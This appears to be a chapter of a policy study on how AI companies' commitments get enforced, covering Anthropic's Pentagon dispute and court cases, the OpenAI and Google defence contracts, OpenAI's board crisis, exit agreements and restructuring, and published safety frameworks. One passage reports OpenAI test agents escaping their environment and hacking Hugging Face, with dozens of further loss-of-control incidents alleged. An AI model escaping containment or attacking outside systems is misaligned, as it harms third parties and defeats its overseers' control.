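Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, was not responding to a protest when it set limits on their military use, but its case shows how much a company may lose by keeping such limits. According to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, the company said in 2024 that it was the first to put its most advanced models on the government's classified networks. It also won one of the four Pentagon contracts in July 2025.

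The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government customers, and in September it insisted on having the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it then dropped all its restrictions except bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. This account comes from the company's court filing, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic argued that mass surveillance of Americans violates fundamental rights. It kept the ban on lethal autonomous warfare because it did not think current models were reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, and thought using them this way would endanger soldiers and civilians.

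The talks collapsed in February 2026. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would label the company a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier whose products might endanger national security. Judge Rita Lin later wrote in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the two men had also barred every defence contractor from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. She described the evidence that the government submitted to justify this as "slim".

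The military had valued Claude. According to an Al Jazeera report cited in Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, it was used in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic says its exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, a figure no court has checked.

The earlier model, in which a company keeps a promise while k ≤ p·L, has no place for a penalty of this kind. If a government will punish the company for keeping the promise, with an expected yearly cost of g, the condition becomes

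k + g ≤ p·L

In the earlier example, the company kept its promise because breaking it would save $25 million a year but bring an expected penalty of $50 million. Now suppose the company sees a one in ten chance that the government will cut it off from business worth $1 billion a year for keeping the promise. Then g is $100 million, which brings the left side to $125 million. That exceeds the expected penalty, so the company breaks its promise even though the enforcer is as strong as before.

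Anthropic kept its limits anyway, though nobody could have forced it to. Its executives may believe in them. Harris and Cho also describe a surge in public adoption of Claude after the government acted, so in this case public attention benefited a company that kept a commitment. The exclusion did not stop Anthropic from raising capital either. Adevărul reports that its listing on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026 raised more money than any before it.

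### OpenAI signs, and users leave

Hours after the government punished Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to supply its models to the Pentagon. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly supported Anthropic's two limits, so many people saw the deal as a betrayal. Nolan (2026) describes the reaction in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*. Many OpenAI employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI research scientist, posted that he did not think "this deal was worth it". Somebody chalked criticism on the pavement outside the company's San Francisco offices. Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store chart for the first time.

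A campaign called QuitGPT urged people to give up ChatGPT, OpenAI's main product. By its own count 1.5 million people had taken part by early March, and the count later rose to 2.5 million. The numbers need some care:

- The campaign did the counting, and signing up on a website is not the same as cancelling a subscription.
- QuitGPT had started weeks before the Pentagon deal, over a large donation by OpenAI's president to a group that supports Trump. Some participants had therefore joined for another reason.
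- OpenAI had claimed 800 million weekly users the previous October. Even if all 2.5 million people had used ChatGPT every week and then stopped, the company would have lost about 0.3 percent of its users.

Sensor Tower, which estimates app use, produced the other widely quoted number. It estimated that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295 percent on Saturday 28 February, to almost four times the previous day's number. That is a large jump from a small base. If one user in a thousand deletes the app on an ordinary day, about four in a thousand did so that Saturday. Deleting the app does not cancel a paid account, and users can reinstall it in a minute.

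Neither figure shows how many people were still away a month later. The surge in Claude adoption that Harris and Cho reported suggests that some of the switching lasted, but people can use both products, and Anthropic was releasing new models. Without records like those of Goya's shoppers, it isn't possible to say how quickly ChatGPT's users returned.

OpenAI gave way within four days of the deal. By 3 March, Altman had told staff that the company "shouldn't have rushed" and that the agreement looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and he had announced new terms. These barred the Pentagon from intentionally using OpenAI's systems for domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that used commercially purchased data such as phone locations. The National Security Agency and the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies could not use the systems without a separate change to the contract.

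It is hard to tell which protesters had the most influence, because customers, staff and the press all objected over the same weekend, and Altman's apology was about how the deal looked. The staff may have mattered most, since OpenAI could easily withstand losing 0.3 percent of its users, but its researchers could move to a rival that many of them had just come to admire.

### What the new terms bind

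The clause on purchased data is the most valuable part of the change. Legal experts told Fortune that current law lets the government buy data about Americans from brokers and use AI to assemble it into detailed pictures of their lives. A promise only to obey the law would still allow this. The rest of the surveillance clause adds less, because it refers back to the Constitution and existing statutes, and the word "intentionally" could allow many exceptions.

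Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, said the new language significantly improved the terms on surveillance but did not address autonomous weapons. He also warned that another clause might undermine the assurances, since OpenAI had published only a small part of the contract. OpenAI employees and outside analysts wanted independent lawyers to read the whole contract.

If the Pentagon breaks its contract with OpenAI, only OpenAI has the right to enforce it. To do so, OpenAI would have to find out what was happening on classified networks, then confront a customer that had just tried to cut a rival off from the whole defence industry. The users and employees who demanded the change cannot enforce the contract because they are not parties to it, unlike the unions in Bangladesh, which were parties to the agreement there.

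It is also unclear why the Pentagon agreed, since The Atlantic reported that Anthropic's request for similar guarantees on purchased data helped end its talks with the Pentagon. The Pentagon may have needed a replacement for Claude and so had less room to refuse, or it may think the wording leaves it free to do what it wants. Both explanations are consistent with what OpenAI has published.

### Google signs in spring 2026

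When news leaked in April that Google was about to let the Pentagon use Gemini, its main family of AI models, on classified networks, close to 600 employees signed an open letter against it. Google signed the deal anyway and made no concession. The letter reached about a thousand signatures, according to a DeepMind researcher who spoke to Fortune anonymously. Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military and would continue to.

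Alex Turner, another DeepMind researcher, wrote that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal. He called the result "shameful". The contract allows "any lawful purpose", and experts who compared it with OpenAI's contract considered it weaker.

| | OpenAI, as amended | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic surveillance | No intentional surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data | "Should not be used for" mass surveillance, with no enforceable duty |
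| Autonomous weapons | Not addressed by the amendment | "Should not be used for" them without appropriate human oversight, with no enforceable duty |
| Safety filters | No known duty to change them | Google must adjust them at the government's request |
| Who could object to a breach | OpenAI | Nobody, since Google has no veto over lawful uses |

Under the third of those terms, Google may have to disable a model's refusals, such as refusing to help plan mass surveillance. Refusals are the only kind of limit that works without anyone monitoring use, including on a classified network. Bullock reads the contract to mean that Google must remove such a safeguard if it stops the government from doing something lawful.

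### Why the staff lost this time

In 2018 about 4,000 of the company's roughly 85,000 employees signed a petition. In 2026 about 1,000 of roughly 190,000 did, so the share fell from nearly 5 percent to about half a percent. If managers treat a petition as a signal of what its organisers could do next, the 2026 signal was about a tenth as strong. People who know the company offer several reasons for the decline.

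Laura Nolan, who resigned over Maven, blames the job market first. Layoffs and cost-cutting have made tech workers easier to replace, and managers hope that AI will replace some of them. She adds that tech staff never organised much while their employers treated them well. Her explanation probably fits ordinary engineers better than DeepMind's researchers, who could find other work easily.

She also says that Google learned from Maven how its staff organise. It shut down many internal mailing lists and the internal social network on which employees had shared information. The walkout of November 2018, months after Maven, had also spread through such channels. The anonymous researcher said that many colleagues did not know about the new contract, because Google had never clearly announced it, and that some had not heard of the letter. In the model's terms, Google had lowered p among its own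 staff.

In 2018, Google could drop Maven without standing out among its rivals. By the spring of 2026, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms, and Anthropic's example had shown how much a company could lose by refusing. Google could truthfully tell its staff that refusing carried serious legal and business risks.

Finally, Google's deal drew less attention than OpenAI's. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI policy at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, was disappointed that it caused so much less debate, although its terms looked worse. OpenAI had signed on the day the government attacked Anthropic, when the whole industry was watching. Google signed two months later, when, he said, the company could hope that "people have moved on and this is the new normal".

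OpenAI in March and Google in April faced the same job market and the same Pentagon, only weeks apart, so neither factor can explain why only OpenAI made concessions. Publicity can explain it, and so can pressure from customers, since nobody organised a mass boycott of Google. The weaker job market and the closed forums better explain why Google's staff won in 2018 and lost in 2026.

The difference between OpenAI and Google in 2026 is smaller than it looks, because protesters at both companies failed to win what Google's protesters had won in 2018, when the company gave up its work on Project Maven. Critics of both companies wanted them to refuse the Pentagon's terms unless these included firm limits. OpenAI changed some of its contract's wording but kept the contract.

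### The courts disagree about Anthropic

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two statutes. According to its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026), a federal court in California suspended one designation on 26 March, and the government appealed a week later. Anthropic challenged the other designation directly in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which refused in April to suspend it. MeriTalk reported that the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military supply during a war, and sided with the government.

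On 27 August Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic in the California case, finding that the designation was invalid under its statute and that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for speaking out about AI. Thayer (2026) argued against the ruling in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He wrote that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that the military can't plan around a vital supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of its product. This is a serious argument, since most people would not want a weapons maker to decide in the middle of a war which lawful orders its missiles can be used to carry out. But it supports ending a contract more than it supports ordering contractors to avoid the company altogether.

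The appeals court in Washington ruled the other way on 25 September, by 2–1 (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but held that the statute depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, the majority reasoned, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would use them to block work the Pentagon considered authorised. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think the law treats a contractor's open and honest enforcement of its terms as a supply-chain risk.

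*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) adds detail on the evidence. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with the government's version of Claude after delivery. The court thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. It also cited tasks the model had refused, although Anthropic had since fixed those problems. The firm points out that the government only had to win once. Contractors still can't use Claude in their work for the Pentagon, but the ruling does not bar it from the rest of the federal government.

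By this reasoning, a limit on AI use that exists only on paper, like Google's, gives the Pentagon no cause for concern. A limit that the model itself applies is much harder to break without anyone noticing, but it also led the court to accept that Anthropic was a risk.

Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling could affect every government contractor. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reported on 18 November that the administration had opposed the request because it saw no legal question of broad importance. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably rehear the case because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Krumins and Ligon (2026), in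 *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, still listed the case as ongoing in November.

The courts are deciding how the government may treat a company that insists on limiting military use of its AI, not whether those limits should exist. Even if the company won completely, the ruling would not settle what the military may do with AI, and the Pentagon can buy from companies that don't ask for limits.

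### A limit in law

Congress could apply the same limits to every supplier. Several Democratic senators introduced bills on military AI in the months after the dispute, and in June the Senate Armed Services Committee put a version into its draft of the annual defence bill. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona contributed a part that aims to keep people in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The committee's Republican majority accepted the language, so it had support from both parties.

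The draft bill would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A Pentagon directive already contains that phrase without clearly defining it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill would add requirements that operators be able to supervise a system and shut it down, and that the system record how it selected targets. It would also forbid using AI in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. Putting the directive into law would make it more durable, since a defence secretary can rewrite a directive but not a statute.

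The draft would not give Anthropic what the company asked for. The committee largely endorsed autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. On domestic surveillance, the draft is less specific than the rival Democratic bills. The Pentagon's testing office would check that the systems work as intended, but it would be a weak enforcer because it belongs to the organisation it would supervise and the Pentagon has asked to cut its budget by two-thirds. Citizens would probably find it hard to enforce the rules by suing, as people in Illinois can, because they would rarely learn of a breach.

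The timing of the bills suggests that the controversy helped, although some of the proposals predate it. Members of both parties had already sought the ban on AI making nuclear launch decisions in 2023. The dispute gave people with proposals already drafted a chance to add them to a bill that Congress passes almost every year, as Kingdon's account of policy windows would predict.

This year's bill is less certain than usual. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes a Republican majority trying to settle its priorities before handing over control. The House and Senate disagree most about the total budget and possible renewed military action against Iran. Senator Tim Kaine told reporters he expected the bill and the defence budget to "get resolved at the same time", according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. Lau,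 Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reported that lawmakers were still arguing on 1 December over what to attach to the bill, including limits on chip exports to China. The incoming Democratic majority also plans to investigate how federal agencies use AI for surveillance.

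## OpenAI's board, its staff and the state attorneys general

A body can have legal power over a company without an act of Congress. OpenAI's board used such power in November 2023 to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees had no legal say in the decision, but they got him reinstated within five days.

### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most human work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 the charity set up a company under its control to raise money from investors, and capped their profits. The charity's directors were unusually free of outside control, since they chose their own successors, answered to no shareholders and could remove the chief executive by majority vote.

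On Friday 17 November four of the six directors dismissed Altman. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them and gave almost no details. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, resigned the same day. By Monday Microsoft had offered to hire both men and anyone who followed them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it too, although he had voted for the dismissal. Late on Tuesday the board agreed to take Altman back.

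Nobody seriously disputed that the board had the right to dismiss Altman. A law firm later reviewed the dismissal and concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, though Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him. But the directors controlled neither the money nor the staff. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion, much of it as computing power, and OpenAI trained its models in Microsoft's data centres. Microsoft also had a licence to OpenAI's technology, so it could have hired the staff and continued their work with much of the same software. The employees held a share of OpenAI's future profits, and investors were about to buy some of it at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. That sale would probably have collapsed if Altman had not returned.

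According to the employees' letter, the board had told executives that letting the company be destroyed could be "consistent with the mission". A charity may close a business that no longer serves its purpose, but most of OpenAI's staff would have continued the same work at Microsoft, which had no duty to OpenAI's mission. The board could therefore have enforced its decision only by giving up its influence over the technology.

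The letter was also a much stronger signal than the Google petition against Project Maven. More than 90 percent of OpenAI's employees signed it, and they had little to lose by leaving because each of them had an offer from Microsoft. Money was one motive, but many also admired Altman, and the board had given them no good reason to accept his dismissal.

The board may also have had trouble getting information. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, said in a May 2024 interview that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had withheld information for years. Bret Taylor, who became chairman after the crisis, replied that the law firm's review had found that the dismissal was not based on concerns about product safety.

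This case counts against the institutional theory. Legal authority is evidently not enough when the people under it can leave together and continue their work elsewhere. It would be circular to decide afterwards that the board was never a real institution, because before the crisis anyone asked who could enforce OpenAI's mission would have named the board.

But the employees' victory lasted partly because it changed who had the power to dismiss Altman. Toner, Sutskever and a third director, Tasha McCauley, left the board, and Altman regained his seat in March 2024. The directors who had dismissed him no longer had the votes to do it again, so the staff did not have to keep threatening to resign. He was still chief executive in November 2026.

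### The exit agreements

Six months later OpenAI was in a dispute with former employees, and this time the binding contract favoured the company. On 17 May 2024 Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it or reveal that they had made the promise. Anyone who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left in April, refused, although he said the stake made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth.

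Altman wrote the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should not have existed and that he had not known about it. On 22 May Vox published company documents from April 2023 that gave OpenAI broad powers to cancel equity and carried Altman's signature. Vox also reported that the company had pressed some people to sign within seven days.

On 23 May OpenAI wrote to its former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from the promise not to criticise the company, unless the company had made the same promise in return. OpenAI still decided who could sell their stakes when it arranged a sale to investors, which gave it another way to pressure critics. After more reporting in June, it said that former staff could sell on the same terms as current ones.

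The written release made this concession unusually secure, because a former employee whom OpenAI sued for criticising it could show the letter to a judge. Google's staff could probably rely on Google's decision to make arbitration optional in the same way. OpenAI also gave up little. It said it had never used the clause, so it lost only the ability to threaten people with it, and that threat had become a disadvantage once every job applicant could read about it.

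It is less clear what protects people who left later. OpenAI said it would remove the clause from its standard departure papers, but it could change that policy for new staff. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter asking companies to give up such clauses and let staff report dangers anonymously. In July, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements had also discouraged staff from going to federal regulators.

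California took up part of this in its 2025 law on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. Since January 2026, developers of these models may not use contracts to stop certain employees from reporting a serious danger to the authorities, or punish them for doing so. Large developers must also offer an anonymous way to report concerns inside the company. The protection covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out many engineers. It applies to reports made to officials or responsible colleagues and gives no general right to criticise an employer publicly, so the May 2024 release goes further than the law on that point.

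A federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025 would protect a wider range of AI workers and make waivers of their rights unenforceable. Since August 2026, the European Union's general whistleblower rules have protected people who report breaches of its AI Act.

### The plan to end the charity's control

The board crisis had worried investors because a charity's directors had put tens of billions of dollars at risk in an afternoon. In December 2024 OpenAI published a plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' returns. The charity would get shares and fund work in health, education and science, but it would lose control of the business. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed the plan, notes that the charity would have had no explicit connection to AI safety. OpenAI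 argued that it needed far more capital and that investors wanted ordinary shares. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, later made part of a large investment conditional on a restructuring by the end of 2025.

Critics could not block OpenAI's planned conversion, but two state officials possibly could. OpenAI had incorporated its charity in Delaware. The state's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review on 9 October 2024 after news reports of the plan, which she could in theory challenge, according to Axios' *OpenAI's for-profit plan questioned by Delaware Attorney General* (2024). The attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, in this case "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, supervises charities that operate or hold assets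 there.

In April 2025 Not For Private Gain published an open letter asking both attorneys general to stop the conversion. Its signatories included former OpenAI employees and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. A coalition of Californian charities and community groups petitioned Bonta, and Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, was suing it over the same issue. On 5 May OpenAI announced that the charity would keep control. It said it made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general.

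Ten days later, OpenAI (2025) wrote to Bonta that many of the legal arguments in a petition against it "collapse under a fair account of the facts".

It is uncertain how much the critics contributed. Jennings's office says that OpenAI changed its plan after "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta, and her review began six months before the open letter. Bonta's investigation had lasted a year and a half by October 2025, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025). But Public Citizen, a consumer group, had asked him to examine OpenAI's charitable status in January 2024, weeks after the board crisis, so critics may have helped to start the California inquiry. News reports certainly prompted the Delaware inquiry. The open letters then gave officials detailed legal arguments and showed that a challenge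 would have support.

Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* asked the two attorneys general to reject OpenAI's revised plan too, arguing that the organization had clearly functioned as a for-profit corporation since at least November 2023.

### What the attorneys general required

Jennings and Bonta let the revised plan go ahead in October 2025. The charity, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the business, a stake worth $130 billion, according to KPBS (2025). It controls the company through special shares that give it the sole right to appoint directors. Bonta, who could have challenged the plan in court, told Fortune (2025) that he would "not be in court opposing" it.

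In return OpenAI accepted conditions, several of them about safety:

- When the company's directors decide safety and security questions, they may consider only the mission. They must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation. It oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys models, and it can demand precautions or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
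- The committee's chair, initially the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not the company's. He may attend all the company's board meetings, and he receives whatever its directors receive about safety.
- Within a year, at least one more foundation director must stay off the company's board.
- OpenAI must warn California before it materially changes the committee's authority, and give 21 days' notice before the foundation consents to a change in the company's mission or control.
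- OpenAI will continue to take measures to reduce risks to teenagers and others.

California put its conditions into a signed agreement (California Department of Justice, 2025). Disputes go to the San Francisco Superior Court, and the agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing. Senior people from the company must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter. When a major change requires notice, he can hire experts to examine it at the foundation's expense. The agreement applies only to its two parties, so the coalitions and OpenAI's employees cannot enforce it. Jennings has no similar published agreement, but according to Not For Private Gain, she told reporters that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom".

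These terms meet the definition of an institutional mechanism better than anything OpenAI had before, but they leave some large gaps. The committee can halt a release but has no duty to do so in any particular case. The foundation may give up its special shares, and its control with them. California would get notice and could go to court under charity law, but the agreement does not give it a veto. The agreement also sets no penalty for a breach.

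The two attorneys general also had more leverage before the deal than they have had since. OpenAI needed their consent to secure money that investors had already promised. After the restructuring, an attorney general who wanted more from the company had to prove a violation.

### The first year

The critical website *OpenAI Report Card* graded the company after a year and concluded that it had met the minimum requirements for the foundation's control but not their intent. On 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, as its second director with no seat on the company's board. California's text refers to a "current" director, which might have meant someone already serving, but even these critics accept that Christiano's appointment satisfied it.

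All of the foundation's 11 directors except Kolter and Christiano also sit on the company's board. In 2023 four directors were enough to dismiss Altman. A majority now requires six, so Kolter and Christiano would have to persuade four people who are also responsible for the company's business. The rule that only the mission counts on safety questions helps them, because directors can't use a duty to shareholders as an excuse, but a director could still sincerely believe that the profitable choice is also the safe one.

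Some of the website's other charges are weaker. It argues that the agreement requires the foundation to give the safety committee proper staff and resources, but no paragraph does. The closest one obliges the company to supply, free of charge, whatever the foundation reasonably needs for its mission. The website also claims in one place that OpenAI has closed four safety teams since the restructuring. Elsewhere it spreads the closures over about two years, and the first team, Superalignment, broke up in May 2024, before the restructuring. Closing a team would not itself breach the agreement, because the safety conditions cover who has authority and set no staffing levels.

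In July 2026 experimental OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The conditions spell out the committee's power to halt a release, but these models had not been released. The committee's general power to oversee development does cover testing, but using it depends on someone telling a few part-time directors what is happening in the laboratory. According to the complaint that California later filed, OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days after it began.

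### Whether anyone has enforced the conditions

Both attorneys general have since used their wider legal powers. Bonta announced a formal investigation, and his office served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). Delaware had also served one by early November, a year after it approved the restructuring (Baker, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

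On 16 November California sued the foundation and the company. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and, without adequate oversight, tested models it knew to be dangerous. It also says that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents. Drew Pusateri, a spokesman for OpenAI, told the Associated Press that the suit singled out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He said OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Attorney General Bonta's office.

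The state is suing under its unfair competition law and for public nuisance, meaning conduct that endangers a community. It does not allege a breach of the 2025 agreement, which the complaint's introduction does not mention. Nobody is known to have gone to court to enforce the safety conditions.

The state may have chosen the other laws partly because a breach of the agreement would be hard to prove. OpenAI promised mainly to keep certain powers in certain hands, and it may have done so. The unfair-competition law also lets the state seek penalties and the return of profits, neither of which the agreement mentions. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be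 $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. Courts can count violations in other ways that produce much larger sums. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more, but the case could take years.

The agreement does not seem to have kept the state well informed either. OpenAI had promised regular meetings and timely information about its operations. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reported that the company said it looked forward to providing information when the subpoena arrived. Less than seven weeks later, California complained that it had received little beyond blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages, and it is now asking a court to help. This is one side's allegation in a lawsuit, but if it is accurate, the state's right to meet executives every quarter did not get it the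 information it sought.

### Why the outcomes differed

The OpenAI employees who wanted Altman back in 2023 won fastest because the company could not operate without them. That power is harder to use for safety, because employees had a large financial interest in Altman's return, while one who wants OpenAI to delay a profitable model is asking colleagues to risk their wealth. No safety protest at OpenAI has come close to the 700 signatures of 2023, which were backed by job offers. When staff objected to the Pentagon contract in 2026, they won changes to its wording.

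Former employees had no such power in 2024, but a reporter with the documents was enough to change OpenAI's exit agreements, because the agreements worked only while few people knew about them. Publicity would have been less effective against a practice that OpenAI could defend openly or that earned it money.

The coalitions of 2025 could not withhold labour, and their complaint was already public, so they needed someone who could take OpenAI to court. The result was slower and less complete, but it gave a public official a continuing right to be told about changes. OpenAI, too, treats the two attorneys general as important. In April 2026 it asked them to investigate Musk, weeks before his case against it went to trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026).

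If the foundation's directors tried to dismiss a chief executive again, the conditions would not stop the staff from leaving. The foundation is much richer on paper than the charity was in 2023, but its stake in OpenAI would lose most of its value if the employees left. If the directors gave in to the staff, the conditions would still allow a state attorney general to act, and an attorney general's office does not depend on OpenAI's employees.

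California depends on OpenAI economically. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a report that the state attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, which helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. The first condition in the 2025 agreement is unrelated to safety and keeps OpenAI's headquarters in California, though the company can move them after giving the state 21 days' notice. This dependence might lead the state to go easy on OpenAI, so Bonta's lawsuit is some evidence that the company has not captured it, although his successors may weigh the money differently.

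## Published safety frameworks and the laws that now cover them

California's agreement with OpenAI allows the company's safety committee to halt a release that OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit. OpenAI sets those thresholds, and can change them, in its Preparedness Framework, one of about a dozen safety frameworks that AI developers have published since 2023. At first, nobody outside a company could enforce its framework. California and the European Union now have rules about these frameworks, so one can compare how companies treated their promises before and after outsiders could enforce them.

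### Promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and to reward people who report flaws. There was no penalty for breaking the commitments, and the White House created no way to monitor compliance.

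Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what the 16 companies had done by the end of 2024. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned a point only if its own published material showed that it had kept the promise. Two team members scored every company separately and agreed about three-quarters of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

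The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, and Apple came last with 13. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of the 16 scored zero and the average was 17 percent. The body of the paper gives this average as 22.9 percent, which doesn't fit the scores it reports. Every company described what its models could do, which also helps to advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government.

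A low score, especially on security, may mean that a company disclosed little rather than that it broke its commitments. Companies may also have scored well for things they would have done anyway. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent and the next eight 45 percent, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were a better fit for the first group's existing business practices. Companies that don't generate images or audio also got points for the commitment to label such content, which they could hardly fail. The scores describe a single date, so they can't show whether compliance improved or worsened over time.

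### What a framework contains

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers promised to publish safety frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI had already done so in 2023. Twelve companies had a framework by late 2025.

The core of a framework is a set of if-then rules. If a developer worries that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the framework should specify how the developer will test for that, what result counts as dangerous, and which safeguards must then be in place. It should also specify what happens if the safeguards aren't ready, such as a pause in training, and who decides.

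Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve documents on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic got the highest score, 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent. The standard is demanding for such a young industry, but most of the frameworks also use phrases like "may consider" for important steps such as pausing development. This wording makes the commitments less durable, because a company that only promised to consider a pause can decide against one without breaking its word.

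### How companies revise their frameworks

A company can also change what it has promised. For *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version she or he could find of the twelve frameworks, along with each company's account of its revisions. Seven companies had revised their frameworks. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions and asked whether each had changed materially, in which direction, and whether a reader could have learned this from the company's own account. A change counted as material if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how strong the obligation was, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a test result.

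For example, the second version of Google DeepMind's framework set a threshold for a model that "can or has been used" to make AI development substantially faster than in 2020–2024, and gave "2x" as an illustration. In the third version, the threshold applies to a model that "has been used" to make progress substantially faster than "historical rates". Zhu recorded this as a weakening because the new version drops the number and the baseline years, which makes it harder for an outsider to tell when a model has crossed the threshold. It also drops the word "can", so on its face the threshold now applies only once the acceleration has happened.

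Google DeepMind said in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its definitions. A reader would learn that definitions had changed, but not that this one had become vaguer. A partial mention like this counts as silent in Zhu's strict tally but not in the lenient one.

Companies published an account of eight of the twelve revisions, which contained 392 material changes. On the strict count, which treats changes that a company mentioned only in general terms as silent, 64 percent of those changes were silent. On the lenient count, which does not, 30 percent were. xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them.

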